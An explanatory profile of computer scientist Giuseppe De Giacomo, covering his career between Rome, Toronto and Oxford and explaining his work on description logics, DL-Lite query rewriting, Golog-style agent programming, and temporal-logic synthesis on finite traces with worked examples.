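# Giuseppe De Giacomo: his career and his work on logic-based artificial intelligence

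## Who is Giuseppe De Giacomo, and how did his career run?

Giuseppe De Giacomo is an Italian professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. He works on knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with writing facts and rules in a formal language so that a machine can draw conclusions from them. He trained at Sapienza University of Rome and taught there for more than two decades. His early work dealt mostly with logics for describing what a database is about. Much of his later work deals with agents, which are programs or robots that act on their own in an environment, and how they can compute their own programs from a statement of what they should achieve. By early 2025, his page on dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, listed 64 journal articles and 297 conference and workshop papers.

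### Knowledge representation

Suppose, for example, that a university's computer holds one fact, that Anna teaches Logic, and two rules: anyone who teaches a course is a member of staff, and every member of staff has an office. A program can infer that Anna is a member of staff and therefore has an office, even if nobody entered that answer and the program doesn't know which office is hers.

To learn from data instead, an engineer would collect several thousand records of people at the university, mark each one according to whether the person has an office, and fit a statistical model that predicts the mark from the rest of the record. The model may learn the rule without anyone stating it, or it may learn something that merely correlates with it, such as that people with a staff parking permit tend to have offices. The engineer can't easily tell which by looking at the numbers inside the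 model. The great advantage of this approach is that it works where nobody knows how to write the rules. For example, people recognise a cat at once but have never managed to describe in logic what one looks like.

Written rules have the opposite strengths. If the facts and rules are true, every conclusion drawn from them is also true, and a person can trace the steps behind each one. But someone has to write the rules, and a false rule yields false conclusions without warning.

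There is also a mathematical drawback, which matters more for De Giacomo's career. The more a formal language can express, the more work it takes to reason in it, and past a certain point reasoning becomes undecidable, meaning that no procedure always stops with the right answer. Much research in knowledge representation is a search for languages that can state what people need while keeping reasoning decidable, and preferably fast enough to use.

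On his Sapienza home page, De Giacomo gives knowledge representation and automated reasoning as his main research area, and it has been throughout his career. He also works on machine learning. The recent work on his *Papers* page includes many articles on reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible) and a 2025 workshop paper in which he and three colleagues use large language models to generate the formal descriptions that planning programs need.

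### Rome, Stanford, Toronto, Rome

De Giacomo took a master's degree in electronic engineering at Sapienza in 1991 and a PhD there in 1995. His supervisor was Maurizio Lenzerini. Ausiello's short laudatio, *Maurizio Lenzerini*, calls him one of the founders of research on description logics and credits him with starting it in Europe. A description logic is a language for defining classes of things and the relations between them; the rules about staff and offices above are typical of what one writes in it. De Giacomo's thesis, *Decidability of Class-Based Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, belongs to this line of research.

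He was also interested early on in reasoning about actions, a different problem because the facts change as an agent acts. The Linköping University author card *Giuseppe De Giacomo* lists a 1995 paper with Lenzerini on reasoning about simultaneous actions, presented at a symposium at Stanford, and a paper on a related subject with Xiao Jun Chen for the 1996 American national conference on AI. Both predate his first papers with the Toronto researchers who later became his main collaborators on the subject, so his interest can't have started in Toronto.

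After his doctorate, he visited Yoav Shoham, a specialist in systems of interacting agents, at Stanford University. He then joined the Cognitive Robotics group at the University of Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher, working with Hector Levesque and Ray Reiter. In their chapter *Cognitive Robotics*, Levesque and Lakemeyer define the field as the study of what an autonomous robot has to represent and reason about in order to act. They dedicate the chapter to Reiter's memory and present the field as he had envisaged it. The group used the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world.

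De Giacomo kept working with his Italian colleagues after he began working with the Toronto researchers, and he did both for years, though a list of his posts doesn't show this overlap. He lists eight papers for 1997. Three are with Lenzerini, on description logics and structured documents. Three more are with colleagues in Rome who were using logic to plan the movements of a real mobile robot. The other two are with the Toronto researchers.

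He returned to Sapienza as a faculty member in 1998 and rose to full professor (*professore ordinario*, the top rank in Italy) in what is now the Department of Computer, Control and Management Engineering. His Sapienza home page does not give the year of the promotion. At Sapienza he helped create DL-Lite, a family of description logics simple enough to use with large databases, and co-founded the company OBDA Systems. In 2019 he began WhiteMech, a project on self-programming systems funded by a European Research Council grant. He also kept his ties to Toronto after his postdoctoral post there. The University of Toronto's *People* page lists him as an external collaborator of the Cognitive Robotics group, and its *Faculty* page lists him as affiliated faculty of the knowledge representation group. Both pages give Sapienza as his home university.

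### The move to Oxford

De Giacomo is now a professor in Oxford's Department of Computer Science and a Governing Body Fellow of Green Templeton College, one of the university's graduate colleges. The college's *Professor Giuseppe De Giacomo* page lists him as a member of its Estate Committee.

No published source gives the year De Giacomo moved to Oxford. The university and the college do not date the appointment, and neither do the short biographies he attaches to his courses. His *about me* page for a 2020–21 course lists him as a full professor at Sapienza and does not mention Oxford. By 2023–24 he was describing himself as a full professor at both universities and a Senior Research Fellow at Green Templeton, so the appointment falls somewhere between those two academic years.

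It is also unclear whether De Giacomo's post at Sapienza has ended. The University of Oxford's *Giuseppe De Giacomo* page, which includes papers from 2026, describes him as previously a professor there. Green Templeton uses the same wording, and dblp lists Sapienza as a former affiliation. But Sapienza University of Rome's *Giuseppe De Giacomo* page for its doctoral programme, which also includes a 2026 paper, still lists him as a full professor. In 2025–26, De Giacomo again said in *about me* that he held both chairs.

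He had revised the paragraph containing that last item, changing the closing date of the WhiteMech grant from 2024 to 2025 and putting the verb in the past tense, so the item was probably not just copied forward from an earlier year. He was also still offering to supervise doctoral students at either university. Oxford is probably his principal post, with some formal or teaching connection to Rome continuing after the move. The grant seems to have moved with him, since he won it while at Sapienza and CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, now lists an Oxford address for the host institution.

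### Fellowships and service

Three learned societies have made De Giacomo a fellow. In computing this is an honour for past work and carries no salary or duties.

The European fellowship came first. In 2012 ECCAI, the federation of European AI societies now called EurAI, announced De Giacomo as one of nine new fellows. It published no individual citations, so there is no official statement of why he was chosen. His *ECCAI Fellow* entry (2012) in Sapienza's research archive describes the general rules. The programme began in 1999 and honours significant, sustained contributions to AI in Europe, usually over a decade or more after the PhD. Member societies, or any two fellows from different countries, can nominate candidates, and a committee of six fellows and the federation's chair chooses among them. Fellows may make up at most 3% of the member societies' total membership.

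The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is the largest society for computing as a whole, and its fellowship covers everything from chip design to cryptography. On 8 December 2015 ACM (2015) named 42 fellows. Its citation for De Giacomo reads "for contributions to description logics, data management, and verification of data-driven processes". (Michael Wooldridge, who works on systems of many agents and was already at Oxford, became a fellow in the same round.)

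A few months later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for the field, elected De Giacomo as one of its six new fellows for 2016. Fellows must have made significant and sustained contributions to AI, normally over at least ten years, and a committee of nine existing fellows considers the nominations. De Giacomo's citation is for "significant contributions to the field of knowledge representation and reasoning", with applications to data integration, ontologies (formal descriptions of the classes and relations in a domain), planning, and the synthesis and verification of processes. AAAI elected Lenzerini the following year.

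The two citations overlap on description logics and data. Only AAAI's also covers planning and synthesis (computing a program from a specification), where he has focused most of his effort since. All three fellowships came before WhiteMech and his work on constraining learning agents, so none of them can be read as a judgment of either.

Much of De Giacomo's service to the field has been running its conferences, which in computer science matter as much as journals. A programme chair organises the reviewing and has the final say on which papers are accepted. De Giacomo was programme chair of KR, the specialist international conference on knowledge representation, in 2014, and of ECAI, the general European conference on AI, in 2020. ECAI 2020 was planned for Santiago de Compostela but moved online during the Covid pandemic. He was the first-named of the seven editors of its proceedings. In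 2021 he was associate programme chair of IJCAI, the main international conference covering all of AI.

Around 2018, he was also vice-president of KR's steering committee, review editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and an editorial board member of *Acta Informatica*, according to his research group at Sapienza, the Artificial Intelligence and Knowledge Representation Laboratory. He now sits on the board of EurAI and chairs the steering committee of ESSAI, a yearly summer school on artificial intelligence that EurAI recently set up.

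### The people he works with

De Giacomo wrote very few of his papers alone, and the same co-authors recur over decades. Knowing who they are makes his work easier to follow.

Lenzerini was first De Giacomo's supervisor and then his co-author. Diego Calvanese was another of Lenzerini's doctoral students, as listed on *Maurizio Lenzerini's home page*. According to Umeå University's *Diego Calvanese* page, Calvanese received his PhD from Sapienza in 1996 and now divides his time between the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano and Umeå. The three men were publishing together by 1995, and their joint papers account for most of De Giacomo's work on description logics and databases. Calvanese and De Giacomo were still writing together in 2026, by then about AI agents that run business processes.

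Moshe Vardi, of Rice University in Texas, is a logician best known for solving problems in logic by turning them into questions about automata, simple abstract machines that read a sequence step by step and accept or reject it. He and De Giacomo first published together in 1999, when they co-wrote five papers. Four of them, written with Calvanese and Lenzerini, are about database queries. The fifth, by De Giacomo and Vardi alone, applies automata to planning for goals that concern the whole course of events, not only the final state. It is the closest of the five to De Giacomo's current work.

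Levesque and Yves Lespérance, who is at York University in Toronto, first appear as De Giacomo's co-authors in 1997, on a paper about robot programs that have to cope with interruptions. De Giacomo worked with Levesque most often around 2000, but Levesque is not listed as a co-author on any publication since 2018. Lespérance has been a regular co-author for almost thirty years. Reiter also first appears in 1997, on a workshop paper about processes that never end. De Giacomo and the third author, Eugenia Ternovska, published a journal version in 2020, long after Reiter's death.

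Luca Iocchi, a roboticist at Sapienza, was working with De Giacomo by 1996, when they and two colleagues described a mobile robot that chose its movements by logical reasoning. In 2018 Iocchi and Fabio Patrizi, who is also at Sapienza, were co-authors with De Giacomo of the first paper on restraining bolts, which are logical specifications that an outside authority imposes on a learning agent through extra rewards. Patrizi joined the collaboration later than the others. He is not an author of any of the papers from 1996 to 2003, but by 2017 he and De Giacomo were working with the Israeli researcher Ronen Brafman on rewards that depend on an agent's whole history. In 2026 Patrizi, Lespérance and Vardi co-wrote a paper with De Giacomo about how an agent can take on new goals while still pursuing its old ones.

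## What did he contribute to description logics and data integration?

De Giacomo began by looking for the most expressive description logics in which a computer can still always find the answer. He then worked on data integration, the problem of querying several separate databases as if they were one, where the amount of data makes slow reasoning impractical. Ten years after he began, he and his colleagues were simplifying a description logic until it could be used on a database with millions of entries.

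### Classes as programs

In *Decidability of Class-Based Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, De Giacomo (1995) had in mind a medical terminology server, which stores medical concepts and works out how they relate. If a doctor enters a fracture of the eyebrow, the server should reject the entry because fractures occur only in bones. A hospital could also use the server to recognise that a drug is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory, and so warn a clinician who orders it for a patient with a peptic ulcer.

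Describing medicine this way takes a rich language, with inverse relations ("has part" and "part of"), chains of any length (a part of a part is still a part), counting, and statements about named individuals. Some earlier designers accepted reasoning that might never finish or might miss conclusions, and others kept the language small. De Giacomo wanted both a rich language and a reasoning procedure that always stops with the right answer.

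His method built on a discovery by Klaus Schild, who showed in 1991 that description logics correspond to propositional dynamic logics, which computer scientists had designed for reasoning about programs. In dynamic logic, ⟨r⟩φ is true in a state if some run of the program r from that state ends in a state where φ holds, and [r]φ is true if every run does. The two notations have the same mathematical models, with each object read as a state, each class as a statement that is true or false in a state, and each relation as a program that moves between states. The class of people who have some child who is a doctor, ∃child.Doctor, becomes ⟨child⟩Doctor, meaning that some run of the program "child" ends in a state where Doctor holds. The class of people whose children are all doctors becomes [child]Doctor.

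A rule such as "Every doctor is a graduate" can also be translated. It becomes [u](Doctor → Graduate), where u is a program that follows any relation, forwards or backwards, any number of times, so that the rule holds in every reachable state. Let Γ be the translation of all the rules. The rules imply that every C is a D if the formula Γ ∧ C ∧ ¬D can't be true in any state, because then there can be no C that isn't a D. The formula is only polynomially longer than the rules, so any decision procedure for the dynamic logic also decides the description logic, in roughly the same time. Logicians already knew that the problem for dynamic logic with backward steps is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the time can grow exponentially with the length of the input and that no algorithm avoids this in the worst case.

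Schild had left gaps, and De Giacomo and Lenzerini, in *Boosting the correspondence between description logics and propositional dynamic logics* (1994), filled three of them: restrictions such as "at most one mother", number restrictions in general, and statements about individuals. Their treatment of "at most one mother" is a good example of the technique. They replace the restriction with a new letter A, and then require, in every reachable state and for every relevant formula φ, that

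A ∧ ⟨mother⟩φ → [mother]φ.

If one mother satisfies φ, then all of them do. A model may still contain a person with two mothers, but the mothers agree on every relevant formula, and De Giacomo and Lenzerini prove that one can then build a model in which the person has only one. The relevant formulas are roughly the parts of the original formula, so there are few of them and the translation stays short. The EXPTIME bound therefore also holds for the richer logic. De Giacomo and Lenzerini handle individuals by merging states in a similar way, with one new letter for each name. But the two kinds of merging do not combine, so the 1994 paper has no result for individuals in a logic with both inverse relations and "at most one" restrictions.

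In his thesis, De Giacomo extended this into a whole family of logics. He did not write a new algorithm for each one, but reduced reasoning in it to reasoning in a simpler logic that others had already solved or that he had just dealt with. All of them came out EXPTIME-complete. This was better news than it sounds, because reasoning with general rules is already EXPTIME-complete in ALC, a basic description logic with little more than "and", "or", "not" and the two constructions above. By this measure the extra features were free. The results were also new as results about programs. For example, nobody had previously shown how to decide a dynamic logic in which one can require both a program and its reverse to have at most one outcome. (De Giacomo later borrowed the syntax of dynamic logic for LDLf, a language for describing tasks that unfold over time.)

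But a proof by translation does not produce a fast program. In *The Actual Weight of Lightweight Description Logics*, Calvanese (2025) credits the practical breakthrough to the optimised reasoners that Ian Horrocks and others built from 1998. Their work led to OWL, the standard ontology language of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

### Answering a query from views

A company that has bought two competitors may have three customer databases, all with different tables. In data integration, the company writes one description of all the data, users query that description, and software finds the answers in the sources. One way to connect the sources to the description is to treat each source as a view, meaning the stored result of a query over the whole. For example, a source might hold the name and city of every customer who has bought something by post.

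Many different complete databases could have produced the same views, so researchers usually ask for the certain answers, which are those that hold in every complete database consistent with the views' contents.

De Giacomo's papers page lists a long series of papers on this problem with Calvanese, Lenzerini and Vardi, starting in 1999. They studied graph data and regular path queries, which ask for all pairs of objects joined by a path whose labels fit a pattern. In *Rewriting of Regular Expressions and Regular Path Queries* (1999), they gave an algorithm that turns such a query into a pattern over the names of the views. Suppose the query asks which pairs of towns are connected by a train and then either a bus or a ferry, and the only views are a list of train links and a list of bus links. The algorithm produces "train view, then bus view", which gives only correct answers but misses the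 ferries. They proved that the algorithm always yields the largest rewriting that gives only correct answers, and that this rewriting is exact whenever an exact one exists.

The algorithm works with automata that have finitely many states:

1. Build a deterministic automaton for the query, one whose next state is always fixed by the label it reads.
2. Build another automaton that reads view names, and accepts a sequence if at least one way of expanding the views into labels does not fit the query.
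3. Take the complement. The sequences that remain are those for which every expansion fits.

The first and last steps can each increase the number of states exponentially, so the result can be doubly exponential in the size of the query. De Giacomo and his coauthors proved that this bound is essentially the best possible.

A rewriting of this kind can still miss some certain answers. In *Answering Regular Path Queries Using Views* (2000), the same four proved that finding all the certain answers is coNP-complete in the size of the data, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The problem is hard because a view may show only that some path of a given kind joins two objects, not which path. To confirm an answer, a program has to rule out every combination of hidden paths that would make it false, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of stored pairs.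 Another of their papers from 2000 tied the problem closely to constraint satisfaction, the task of choosing values that respect a set of restrictions, such as colouring a map so that neighbours differ. They concluded that even identifying which queries and views are easy would be difficult.

### DL-Lite

With DL-Lite, De Giacomo and his colleagues avoided this sort of case analysis altogether. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2005), in *DL-Lite*, wanted to query ontologies with anything from thousands to millions of individuals, for which the reasoners of the day could take time exponential in the amount of data. In DL-Lite one can write rules like these:

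- Every professor is a member of staff (Professor ⊑ Staff).
- No professor is a student (Professor ⊑ ¬Student).
- Every professor teaches something (Professor ⊑ ∃teaches).
- Anything that someone teaches is a course (∃teaches⁻ ⊑ Course, where the minus sign reverses the relation).
- Everyone has at most one tutor (funct hasTutor).

This short list covers most of what database designers draw in entity-relationship diagrams and what software engineers draw in basic UML class diagrams. The queries are conjunctive, meaning they join several conditions with "and".

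A program can't always answer queries by first adding every fact the rules imply to the database, because that process may never end. Suppose every professor teaches some student, every student has a tutor, and every tutor is a professor. Starting from one professor, the program would have to add an unnamed student, then that student's unnamed tutor, then another student, and so on. The chain might loop back to someone already in the database, but the rules don't guarantee it, and a certain answer has to hold either way. Calvanese and colleagues observe that, in general, no finite database gives the right answers to every query.

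They changed the query instead. Take two of the rules above, that every professor teaches something and that anything someone teaches is a course. The data are Professor(anna) and teaches(bruno, logic), and the query asks who teaches a course. The plain database returns nobody, because it doesn't list any courses. The algorithm, PerfectRef, applies the rules backwards, replacing a condition with another that would guarantee it:

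| Step | Resulting query | Answer from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the original query | teaches(x, y) and Course(y) | nobody |
| Anything someone teaches is a course, so replace Course(y) | teaches(x, y) and teaches(someone, y) | bruno |
| One teacher can satisfy both conditions, so merge them | teaches(x, something) | bruno |
| Every professor teaches something, so replace the remaining condition | Professor(x) | anna |

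The final answer combines the results of all four queries: anna and bruno.

The program needs the merging step to return anna as an answer. Before merging, y appears in two conditions, so both must hold for the same thing. The professor rule guarantees only that anna teaches something, and the program can't use it while the query requires anything more of what she teaches. Merging removes that extra requirement, so the program can then use the rule. If the query had also asked for the names of the courses, the only answer would be bruno with logic, because what anna teaches is unknown.

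PerfectRef uses only the rules and the query, without reading the data. Its output goes to an ordinary database as a query in SQL, the standard database language, so the database can apply optimisations developed over decades. The rewritten query remains correct when rows are added. Contradictions can be found in the same way. After some preparation of the rules, a program can run a few SQL queries to look for a person listed as both a professor and a student, or for someone with two tutors.

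Calvanese and colleagues proved in 2005 that answering a query takes time polynomial in the size of the data, which they believed was the first such result for a description logic. *Tractable Reasoning and Efficient Query Answering in Description Logics* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2007) tightened this bound to LogSpace, meaning that working memory grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data. Calvanese now gives the bound as AC⁰, a still smaller class, and notes that the overall complexity is exactly the same as for ordinary database queries, so the rules don't make query answering scale any worse with the data. In early tests of a prototype the group developed in a project with IBM's Tivoli Laboratory, queries over millions of individuals took a few minutes at most.

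### The price

DL-Lite has no "or", so a designer cannot write that every course is either a lecture course or a seminar. If such statements were allowed, a program would have to reason by cases, and query answering would become coNP-hard in the size of the data, as it is for path queries over views.

Recursive conditions must also be excluded. Suppose anyone with a parent who carries a gene also carries it. To find out whether Anna is a carrier, a program may have to check her parents, then her grandparents, and so on as far back as the records go. An SQL query without recursion follows only a fixed number of links, so a rewriting would need one query for each generation and would never be complete.

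Some versions of DL-Lite also restrict how rules can be combined. They allow both "at most one" restrictions and rules that make one relation part of another (every thesis supervisor is also a tutor, for example), but if everyone has at most one tutor, no other relation may be part of "tutor". Without this restriction, according to Calvanese, reasoning about the rules alone takes exponential time.

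These limits come from the problem itself, not from PerfectRef. Calvanese and colleagues report that even slight extensions of the DL-Lite logics make the problem too hard for this kind of rewriting, and they conclude that these logics are essentially the largest that allow such rewriting.

Even within the limits, the rewritten query can be enormous. If a query has three conditions and the ontology offers ten ways to satisfy each, the full rewriting contains 10³, or 1,000, queries. With ten conditions, it contains ten billion. This number grows exponentially with the length of the query but only polynomially with the size of the ontology, so a long query causes much more trouble than a large ontology with short queries.

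One way to limit this growth is to drop redundant queries. In the example above, teaches(x, something) finds everyone that the two queries before it find, so a program can drop those two and keep the other two. A program can also avoid writing out every combination by defining an intermediate table for each condition, listing the ten ways to satisfy it, and then joining the tables. In the case with ten conditions, this takes a hundred short definitions and one join. It doesn't always work so well, because conditions can interact when they merge. Kikot, Kontchakov and colleagues proved in 2012 that for some ontologies and queries, even rewritings with intermediate definitions must grow exponentially unless they use constants from outside the ontology and the query. Short queries rarely come near this worst case.

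### From the paper to the web standard

The group tried early on to interest the people behind OWL in DL-Lite. In a workshop paper, *Tailoring OWL for Data Intensive Ontologies*, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2005) presented it as essentially the largest part of OWL suitable for ontologies with a lot of data. The W3C's later OWL 2 standard includes three restricted versions, called profiles, for particular uses. One of them, OWL 2 QL, is for querying data in ordinary databases by rewriting. According to the standard, its logical basis is DL-Lite_R, one of the logics from the 2007 paper. DL-Lite_R leaves out "at most one" restrictions, so an OWL 2 QL ontology cannot include the rule about tutors.

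The group developed software alongside the theory. They demonstrated QuOnto, their first reasoner for DL-Lite, in 2005. Mastro followed, and De Giacomo lists papers on it from 2007 to 2013. The 2005 paper assumes a database with one table for each class and relation, but real databases are usually older than the ontology and have a different layout. Mastro therefore also uses mappings, which link each class or relation to a query over the existing tables. This approach is called ontology-based data access, or OBDA. OBDA Systems, the company De Giacomo co-founded, is named after it and started in 2017 as a spin-off from Sapienza. Calvanese's university in Bolzano has its own open-source system, Ontop, and a spin-off from 2019.

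In 2021 the DL-Lite paper won the AAAI Classic Paper Award. Sapienza University of Rome's *AAAI 2021 Classic Paper Award* (2021) says the prize was for the most influential paper from the 2005 conference. On the paper's web page in Bolzano, Calvanese and colleagues describe it as a prize for the most influential AAAI paper in the past 15 years. The narrower description is probably right, since it names the conference where the paper appeared.

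In an invited talk in September 2025, Calvanese looked back on DL-Lite and EL, an older small description logic that researchers in Dresden extended in 2005. He wrote in his abstract that the two families had become "central to both foundational and applied research in the field". As one of DL-Lite's inventors he is hardly neutral, but the W3C's adoption of both logics supports his view. De Giacomo had designed his very expressive logics with medical terminology in mind, but SNOMED CT, one of the largest medical terminologies with 311,000 terms, turned out to fit in EL, a small logic from another group.

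## How did he get from reasoning about actions to programs that are computed automatically?

An ontology describes how things are, but an agent also has to work out how its actions will change them. In the late 1990s, De Giacomo relied on a human programmer to sketch what the agent should do, and the agent reasoned out the rest. By 2015, he and Vardi had a method that computes the whole program from a statement of the goal.

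### Program sketches

In the situation calculus, which the Toronto group used, a situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation after an agent performs action a in situation s. Facts that can change take a situation as an argument, so Open(s) means the door is open in situation s.

The hard part is stating what an action leaves alone. Opening a door doesn't change the robot's battery level or the colour of the walls, and writing a rule for every such non-effect would take far too many rules. Researchers call this the frame problem. Reiter's answer was to write one rule for each changeable fact F:

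F(do(a, s)) ≡ φ⁺(s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬φ⁻(s))

Here φ⁺ is the condition under which action a makes F true, and φ⁻ is the condition under which it makes F false. The door is open after an action if that action opened it, or if it was already open and the action didn't close it.

The Toronto group built a programming language, Golog, on top of these rules. A Golog program can contain the usual sequences, tests and loops, but it can also leave choices open, such as "do this or that" or "pick any object". For example, a mail robot's program could be "while letters remain, pick a letter and deliver it". The programmer doesn't specify the delivery order, so the interpreter uses the rules about actions to find choices that let the program finish.

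De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque presented ConGolog in 1997 and described it in full in 2000. It adds processes that run side by side, interrupts with priorities, and events outside the agent's control. The mail robot can now have a high-priority interrupt for recharging its battery, and people can hand it new letters at any time. The logic defines the language by specifying which single steps each program can take next and whether it may stop. Running two programs side by side then means taking the next step from either one.

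The interpreter still had to search to the end of the program before the robot could make its first move. This is unworkable if the program is long or if the robot has to gather information from its sensors while the program runs. De Giacomo and Levesque therefore designed an interpreter that executes actions as it goes and searches ahead only where the programmer specifies.

In Rome, De Giacomo, Iocchi, Daniele Nardi and Riccardo Rosati were working on a mobile robot called Tino. De Giacomo lists a 1996 paper on planning its movements with CLASSIC, a description logic system. In 1997 the four added sensing, so that a plan could branch on what the robot found, such as whether a door was open.

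### Services as state machines

In 2003 De Giacomo, Calvanese, Lenzerini, Daniela Berardi and Massimo Mecella turned to web services. Their approach, which became known as the Roman model, uses state machines to represent both the available services and the service the client wants, which nobody has built. An algorithm computes a controller that passes each of the client's requests to one of the available services, so that together they behave like that service.

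Suppose a print shop wants to offer a service in which the client prints a document and then chooses to have it stapled or bound. The shop has two machines that print. The first can also staple what it has just printed, and the second can also bind what it has just printed. No controller can provide this service, because it has to choose a machine for the printing before the client has chosen between stapling and binding. If the shop replaces the second machine with one that can bind anything, a controller can provide the service by printing everything on the first machine and using the second only for binding.

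The 2003 method translated the problem into dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs, which De Giacomo had used in his thesis. In later work with Patrizi and others, the algorithm starts with every combination of the services' states. It deletes each combination in which some request by the client would leave the controller without a safe choice, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of services. The 2003 paper appeared at ICSOC, a conference on service-oriented computing, which later gave the paper an award for its influence.

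### A logic for tasks that end

In the Roman model, someone still has to draw the machine they want. De Giacomo and Vardi replaced the drawn machine with a formula. Computer scientists had used linear temporal logic (LTL) since 1977 to describe systems that run forever, such as operating systems. AI researchers borrowed it for plans and business processes, which end, but rarely discussed what difference that makes. De Giacomo and Vardi examined the difference in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

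A trace is a sequence of steps, each of which fixes which basic statements are true. LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces, combines "and", "or" and "not" with these operators:

| Operator | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | there is a next step and φ holds there |
| ●φ (weak next) | φ holds at the next step, or there is no next step |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step |
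| □φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now until just before it |

The symbols are the same as in LTL, but some formulas change their meaning. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ keeps happening forever. On a finite trace, both □◇φ and ◇□φ mean only that φ holds at the last step. An engineer who copies a formula from an operating systems textbook may therefore get something much weaker than intended. Formulas such as □(request → ◇grant), meaning that every request is eventually granted, still work as expected.

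Finite traces suit an agent that receives a goal, makes a plan, carries it out and then waits for the next goal. The formula describes a single task, and the agent can tell when the task is finished.

LTLf can't express some simple patterns, such as the rule that a sensor must take a reading at every second step, with readings in between optional. De Giacomo and Vardi's second logic, LDLf, can. It borrows its notation from dynamic logic. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting now matches the pattern ρ and ends at a step where φ holds, and [ρ]φ means that every stretch starting now that matches ρ ends at a step where φ holds. The sensor rule is [(true; true)*]reading, where "true; true" stands for any two steps and the star means any number of repetitions.

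The patterns ρ are regular expressions, the notation programmers use to search text, with some additions. Regular expressions alone can describe everything LDLf can, but they have no direct way to write "and" or "not", and adding "not" makes reasoning about them extraordinarily hard computationally. LDLf avoids this problem. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is no harder for LDLf than for the less expressive LTLf, in the sense that both problems are PSPACE-complete. This means that each can be solved using memory polynomial in the length of the formula and is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

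The new logics can also express much of the Toronto work. Reiter's rule for a changeable fact becomes an LTLf formula about the current step and the next. A Golog sketch over a fixed, finite set of objects becomes a regular expression, so one LDLf formula can require that a plan follow the sketch and reach the goal. The translation loses something, because a temporal formula describes only what happens on a trace. It can forbid an action when its preconditions fail, but it can't state that the action is possible when they hold.

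### From formula to program

In reactive synthesis, the environment controls some of the basic statements and the agent controls the others. A strategy tells the agent what to do next, given everything the environment has done so far. The task is to find a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does, or to establish that there isn't one. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, solve it as follows:

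1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. This automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that it can have several possible next states.
2. Make it deterministic with the subset construction, a textbook method from 1959 in which each new state is a set of old ones.
3. Treat the result as a board game. At each step the environment and the agent set their statements, which together determine the next state. The agent wins if it stops in an accepting state.
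4. Work backwards. Start with the set of accepting states, add every state from which the agent can force the game into the set in one step, and repeat until the set stops growing. A winning strategy exists if the start state is in the final set.
5. Read off the strategy. In each state, the agent makes a move into a state that joined the set earlier.

In one example, the environment decides at each step whether to make a request. The agent sees this, decides whether to grant, and then decides whether to stop. A trace has at least one step, so the agent can't win by stopping before it begins.

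For the goal □(request → ◇grant), the automaton needs three states: Start; Clear, where no request is waiting; and Pending, where one is. Only Clear is accepting. Any grant leads to Clear, so Start joins the winning set in the first round. The agent grants at the first step and stops.

Now add □(request → ¬grant), meaning that the agent must never grant while a request is being made. The automaton gains a state, Failed, from which there is no way back:

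| State | If the environment makes a request | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start | grant → Failed; wait → Pending | grant or wait → Clear |
| Clear (accepting) | grant → Failed; wait → Pending | grant or wait → Clear |
| Pending | grant → Failed; wait → Pending | grant → Clear; wait → Pending |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

The agent can no longer force the game from Start or Pending into Clear, because the environment can always make another request. The winning set never grows beyond Clear, so no strategy guarantees success.

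Suppose the agent may assume that requests pause at some point. Then it can win again. It waits while requests keep coming, grants at the first pause and stops. This depends on the order of moves. If the agent had to decide before seeing whether there was a request, it wouldn't know when to grant. (Papers in this field differ on who moves first, so one can't always carry a result over from one to another without checking.)

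The assumption has to be about what the environment would do if the game continued. If an engineer instead wrote it into the goal, as "if some step has no request, then the agent meets both conditions", the agent could stop after one step with a request still waiting. That trace has no step without a request, so the conditional is true even though nobody has received a grant. A 2020 paper by De Giacomo, Vardi and two others handles assumptions about an environment's long-run behavior separately from the goal.

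The first two steps of the method can each increase the size exponentially, while solving the game takes time linear in the number of states. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 for n = 2 and about four billion for n = 5.

Synthesis for finite traces has the same worst-case complexity as synthesis for ordinary LTL. Its advantage is in the second step, making the automaton deterministic, where the standard subset construction is enough. That construction doesn't work for automata on infinite traces, and De Giacomo and Vardi wrote in 2015 that nobody had a good algorithm for making those deterministic and that almost no tools existed. In ordinary planning under uncertainty, where the goal is just to reach some state, the automaton is deterministic from the start, and the method is only singly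 exponential.

All of this assumes that the agent sees everything the environment does. De Giacomo and Vardi dropped this assumption in *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2016). The usual approach in planning, which keeps track of every state the world might be in, would add a third exponential to the running time. They avoided this by hiding the unobservable statements while building the automaton.

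### When nothing guarantees success

Ordinary synthesis returns nothing if there is no winning strategy. This is unhelpful when, for example, the requests come from an office worker who isn't trying to defeat the agent and will probably pause sooner or later. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin compute a strategy for such cases in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), a paper partly funded by WhiteMech.

One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other succeeds and in at least one where the other fails. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. In the example, an agent could ignore the first pause and grant at the second, but it would succeed only if there were two pauses. Granting at the first pause dominates this strategy because it succeeds in all of those environments and also in those with only one pause. Granting at the first pause is a best-effort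 strategy even with no assumption about pauses, although it fails if the requests never stop.

To find such a strategy, the algorithm solves two games on the same automaton, one in which the environment opposes the agent and one in which it helps. The agent follows its winning strategy from the hostile game wherever it has one, and otherwise its strategy from the friendly game. In the example, the agent cannot force a win from Start or Pending, so it follows the friendly strategy there, which correctly has it wait during requests and grant at a pause. If the engineer does supply an assumption, the algorithm must solve a further game to work out which moves the environment can make without violating that assumption.

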